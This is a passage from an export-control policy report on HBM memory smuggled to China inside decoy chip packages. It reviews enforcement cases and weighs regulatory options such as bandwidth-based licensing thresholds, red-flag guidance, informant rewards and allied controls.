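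The lack of announced charges since November means little, because a month is too short for a news report to lead to any. The allegation against CoAsia and Faraday is a better test of enforcement, because SemiAnalysis disclosed it privately in January 2025, 22 months earlier. Even 22 months is not long for such an investigation. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, in 2024 and inspected it alongside Singaporean officials in June 2025. The Justice Department then took the lead, and by mid-November 2026 neither department had announced charges.

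### How other schemes came to light

The TSMC case is the closest parallel, because a manufacturer sold to an apparently ordinary customer and its products ended up at Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights found TSMC's dies in a Huawei accelerator. TSMC traced them to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same week it issued its rule on logic dies, but this was far too late to stop the deliveries. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each.

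Nearly 20 months after SemiAnalysis published its allegation about decoy packages, BIS had neither listed anyone nor changed the wording of the exclusion. The difference from the TSMC case may be due to the evidence, because a laboratory had found TSMC's dies inside a Huawei product, whereas nobody has publicly presented a decoy package.

The largest American case concerns whole servers. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the arrest on 19 March 2026 of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. In 2024 and 2025 they allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. They are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. If the allegations are true, the scheme began at least a year before the arrests and deceived the inspectors who visited.

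Taiwanese prosecutors opened a separate investigation after those arrests. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) reports that they indicted nine people on 24 August, after three months. According to 商傳媒's *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國* (2026), the defendants include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. Prosecutors say the group falsely claimed to have installed 130 Nvidia B300 servers in Taiwan. Seventy-four went to China, and Taiwanese customs officers became suspicious and stopped the other 56. At eight chips per server and eight stacks per chip, the 74 servers contained about 4,700 stacks of HBM3E.

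The charges in that case are mainly breach of trust and forgery. Sending the servers from Taiwan to China was not directly illegal under Taiwanese law, as 商傳媒 notes in a second article, although American rules still applied. Taiwanese prosecutors would find it harder to use the same charges against the organiser of a decoy scheme. The smuggler in The Information's account owns the design firm, so he has no employer to betray, and he can describe his weak processor truthfully on the export papers. Prosecutors would probably need evidence of a specific lie, such as a false statement to the packaging firm about who was buying the processors.

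In another Taiwanese case, false papers allegedly worked for years. *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴* (曹, 2026) reports that prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people in October for reselling controlled American chips, which can be used in radar receivers and jammers, to Hong Kong. Starting in 2017, about nine years before the indictment, the group allegedly named Taiwan's state weapons institute as the final user, forged its seals, and relabelled chips from other countries as made in Taiwan. Prosecutors put the illegal profit at more than NT$300 million and are asking for ten years in prison for the alleged leader.

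### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act, the American law behind these rules, requires a wilful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that American law covered the goods, that the transaction needed a licence nobody had obtained, and that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

In a case about the decoy package itself, the hardest point to prove would be that the package needed a licence. The prosecutor would have to persuade a court that processing was not its "dominant function", a phrase BIS has never defined. That vagueness would also make wilfulness harder to prove. An exporter whose lawyer had advised that the package was legal could say he believed the advice, and courts are reluctant to convict people under rules they could reasonably have read differently.

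A prosecutor could avoid much of this argument by basing the charge on what happened next. If the organiser arranged for a workshop to remove the stacks and sell them, the prosecutor could charge a conspiracy to transfer loose HBM without a licence. If the organiser knew that the memory was for Huawei's chips, the separate rule on Huawei might apply regardless of how BIS classified the package. Messages about the buyers, the removal or the price of a loose stack would be the best evidence for either charge. Because the crime in a conspiracy is the agreement itself, the prosecutor might not need to recover a package, though a jury would find one persuasive.

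Fines are easier to impose because in most civil cases BIS doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. It can fine up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $100 million for 100,000 stacks at an assumed $500 each. BIS would still have to show that the export needed a licence, so a packaging firm could contest the meaning of "dominant function" here too. The usual time limit is five years, which gives the government until early 2030 to act on shipments from early 2025.

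Any case would also need a defendant whom American courts can reach. A memory maker or a large packaging firm does business in the United States and would have to respond in court. The owner of a small design firm could stay in a country that won't extradite him, and American courts have little power over a workshop in Shenzhen.

### Warning signs from BIS

AI Frontiers proposes that BIS issue a red flag to chipmakers, packaging firms and outside vendors about orders that package advanced HBM so that it is easy to remove after export. It also calls for an investigation into whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied such packages, and for penalties if they did.

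A company that ignores a published red flag can't easily claim later that it suspected nothing, even though the red flag doesn't ban anything. This would help prosecutors prove wilfulness, the weakest part of a criminal case. Publishing a red flag would also be cheap, and it would be quick because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to invite public comment before changing export rules, as it noted when it extended the suspension of its ownership rule in November.

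The warning would be less effective against a smuggler who orders ordinary underfill and accepts more broken stacks. It should therefore also mention processors that cannot use the memory beside them, because changing the underfill would not remove that sign. BIS does not appear to have issued such a warning.

### A rule that counts the memory

BIS could also change the test so that packaging HBM with a weak processor no longer makes the memory exportable. Patel and colleagues write that HBM should "by no means" be allowed to reach China, which, taken literally, would also stop licensed sales of Nvidia's chips. Neither they nor AI Frontiers proposes a threshold for packages, though the rule's effect would depend heavily on it.

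One option is to compare the memory bandwidth with the processor's TPP. The table uses published specifications for real chips. The decoy is the earlier example of a processor that performs 5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, here with four HBM3E stacks.

| Package | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | GB/s per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 15,800 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 2,370 | 1.7 |
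| AMD Alveo U280 (programmable chip) | 460 | 196 | 2.3 |
| NEC Vector Engine 20A (scientific computing) | 1,530 | 196 | 7.8 |
| Occamy (research chip) | about 820 | 49 | 17 |
| Decoy with four HBM3E stacks | 4,920 | 80 | 62 |

A limit of 20 would catch the decoy and nothing else in the table. But the smuggler could get under it with a processor that has a TPP of about 250, or 15 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is still weak. If the faster processor added $50 to the cost of a package, that would be $12.50 a stack, which is trivial when the memory sells for $4,000.

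A limit on total bandwidth would be harder to avoid. If the limit were 1,000 gigabytes per second, a package with even one HBM3E stack would need a licence for China, whatever its processor did. The Alveo card and Occamy would be under the limit, but the NEC processor would exceed it. A decoy with two HBM2E stacks would also be under the limit, and its memory would still be of some use for Huawei's 910C. BIS would have to count each stack at the memory maker's rated speed. Otherwise a smuggler could design a processor that ran the memory at half speed, declare the lower figure, and sell a stack that worked at full speed once removed.

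The US government has controlled chips based on their memory once before, when it required licences in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. That shows the approach is workable, although the H20 and MI308 are well-documented products from large companies.

### The burden on lawful chips

A wider rule would also cover companies that put HBM beside a modest processor for legitimate reasons, as in Kiwimoore's networking chip, for which Faraday obtained the HBM. If BIS treated such packages like loose HBM, it would normally refuse a licence for sale to a Chinese buyer, so a genuine product could suddenly lose its market.

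The reaction to the November 2026 rule gives some idea of the resistance. The rule made it harder for packaging firms to clear chips for designers in certain countries. It reportedly raised concern about the effect on Samsung's contract chipmaking business and on South Korean packaging firms, which make up six of the 24 on the approved list. The smaller designers that relied on these firms' certificates lack the approved status that larger designers can obtain.

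A rule on memory should be much less burdensome, however. Few products combine HBM with a processor below the existing TPP limits, and the licence requirement would apply only to China and other restricted destinations. A Korean company selling a networking chip to a European customer would be unaffected, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent. BIS estimates that submitting an application takes about 30 minutes, so the main burden would come from delays and refusals.

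BIS could reduce those costs with an exception for finished packages. The exporter would name the designer and the final customer, show that the processor uses most of the memory's bandwidth, and report how many packages it had shipped. This would work well for a company with a real product and a few large customers. It would be harder to apply to a chip sold through distributors to hundreds of small buyers, and some Chinese companies would rather use another supplier than tell the American government what they buy. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how much memory reaches China in decoy packages, which nobody has measured.

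### Knowing the final buyer

BIS could instead put the duty on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Before shipping loose stacks, a memory maker would have to identify the designer and expected customers of the chip that would use them, even when it sold through a distributor. Chip manufacturers already have similar duties under the January 2025 rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era control so that chipmakers adequately vet their customers. Patel and colleagues think the existing checks on chip orders are insufficient because they believe Huawei still gets chips from TSMC through shell companies.

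Three companies make nearly all HBM, so BIS would have few suppliers to supervise. The burden on them would be modest, since they already work closely with chip designers. But the New Taipei case shows the limits of a duty that ends with a signed form. Sellers there required buyers to name the final user in writing, and sometimes required a check on the customer's customer. The group allegedly met these requirements with forged seals. A smuggler who owns a design firm could just as easily provide a list of fictitious server makers. The duty would be much more effective if the memory maker had to telephone some of the listed customers or see the chip working.

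Samsung and SK Hynix might also object to the United States regulating sales between two companies in South Korea or Taiwan. It already regulates such sales when the seller knows the buyer has a Chinese parent company, but a duty to investigate every buyer would go further. No bill or draft rule appears to impose such a duty on memory makers.

### Paying informants and hiring investigators

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who expose export violations. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. AI Frontiers supports large rewards funded by the resulting penalties, protection for informants, and anonymous reporting.

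Rewards for informants suit this trade because a few engineers at a packaging firm could recognise a decoy that an outsider would struggle to identify. If the government collected the $100 million maximum in the earlier example and paid an assumed 20% of it, the informant would receive $20 million. That would give almost anyone on a production line a strong reason to report, so a smuggler would have to worry about every employee who saw the package.

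The reward depends on collecting a fine, though. A large packaging firm could pay, but a smuggler's shell company in Hong Kong might have no money the United States could reach, so informants would have more reason to report big companies than the people who organise the trade. An engineer in Taiwan or South Korea who reported a violation might also be fired or sued over trade secrets, and an American law could offer only limited protection. BIS staff would also have to read the tips, including the worthless ones.

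AI Frontiers describes BIS enforcement as heavily short of resources and, in February 2026, was still urging Congress to approve the president's request for $303 million, a 60% increase. That implies an existing budget of about $190 million and an increase of about $114 million a year. The increase is less than a twentieth of the alleged value of the Super Micro scheme, though it would pay for much more than chip cases.

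More investigators could visit design firms and compare their memory orders with their sales, but they could not settle what "dominant function" means, and they would depend on their superiors to pursue what they found. In a letter of 12 November, the senior Democrats on the Senate Committee on Finance and House Committee on Ways and Means (2026) cited reports that Commerce had suspended its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia contacted the department. Four days later, Commerce and the Justice Department described a continuing criminal investigation and said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. Both accounts could be partly true if Commerce paused its own work while prosecutors took over, but the departments did not address whether Nvidia had contacted Commerce.

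### Seoul and Taipei

American officials have no power to search a packaging firm in Taiwan or seize a memory maker's sales records in South Korea. Patel and colleagues consider South Korea's cooperation key because Samsung has historically sold so much memory to China. South Korea could add HBM to its own control list, require permits for sales to unfamiliar design firms, or share customs records with American investigators. Taiwan could take the same steps for finished packages.

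A Korean listing would let Korean prosecutors bring cases at home, which would remove much of the difficulty with American jurisdiction. But South Korea would be restricting its most valuable export industry for the sake of an American policy, and Beijing could retaliate against Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment six months late or never, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

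South Korea has so far concentrated on helping its companies cope. *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* (안, 2026) reports that the country's trade ministry held a first "trade security dialogue" with companies on 28 April, so that their concerns would inform negotiations and policy. The forum could later develop common checks on HBM buyers, but that wasn't its stated purpose. Taiwan has done more, and its prosecutors' two cases in 2026 show that they will act on smuggling when they can charge an offence under Taiwanese law.

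The United States could also put pressure on countries that tolerate evasion. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened such countries with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American control system. The threat concerns evasion of that rule, whose data-centre control excludes HBM. It would be easy to extend the threat to memory, but using it against South Korea could lose more cooperation than it gained.

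### Bills about other parts of the problem

The Chip Security Act, the bill that had made the most visible progress, would have the government verify the location of exported chips through technology built into them. This would barely affect diverted memory, because the location checks track the processor. According to Kozlowskyj, the bill was cleared for a vote of the full House on 26 March 2026, and she expects the industry to resist it because of the cost and complexity. The bill does not appear to have become law.

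The bill could even make memory more attractive to smugglers. Kozlowskyj thinks smuggling networks will probably respond to tighter enforcement by moving components instead of finished hardware, and HBM in a decoy package is one such component. Congress has also considered a Remote Access Security Act to control Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. BIS's November rule now does part of what the act would do, without new legislation.

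Political interest has grown since the autumn, mostly because of Nvidia. 이석우 (2026), in *對中 강경파로 주도권 넘어간 美의회*, links a new phase of tighter controls to the scandal around Jensen Huang and his departure as the company's chief executive. On 18 November the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026) publicised an interview in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, discussed the urgent need for Congress to pass export control legislation. This attention could help a provision on HBM pass, but lawmakers' public complaints have mainly concerned Nvidia's processors.

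### HBM in the trade talks

China has asked the United States to loosen the HBM controls. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly to Unveil AI Breakthrough, Potentially Cutting China’s HBM Reliance* (2025) relays an August 2025 Financial Times report that Beijing wanted the concession as part of a trade deal before a possible summit. Patel and colleagues point out that China did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. They conclude that Beijing also sees memory as its main constraint. Beijing might instead have asked first for what seemed easiest to get, but the request is consistent with the shortage that followed.

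The United States does not appear to have granted it, and 3A090.c remains in force. Washington has been more flexible about finished accelerators. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, which contain HBM, to China, with a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. AI Frontiers argues that if the aim is for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's, the United States still has every reason to keep Huawei short of memory, including HBM shipped inside decoys.

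As part of the trade talks, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to subsidiaries, and it has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In AI Frontiers' view, diplomacy also led BIS to shelve a plan to add CXMT to the Entity List. On the day BIS's extension of the suspension took effect, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes China's extension to the eighth round of talks.

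The matching dates suggest that the two governments are trading one suspension for the other. If BIS lets its suspension lapse in January, suppliers would have to check who owns the buyer of a package. If the talks produce another extension, a new rule on packaged HBM would probably face the same pressure. Red-flag guidance or a prosecution under existing law would be easier to pursue without reopening the trade deal.
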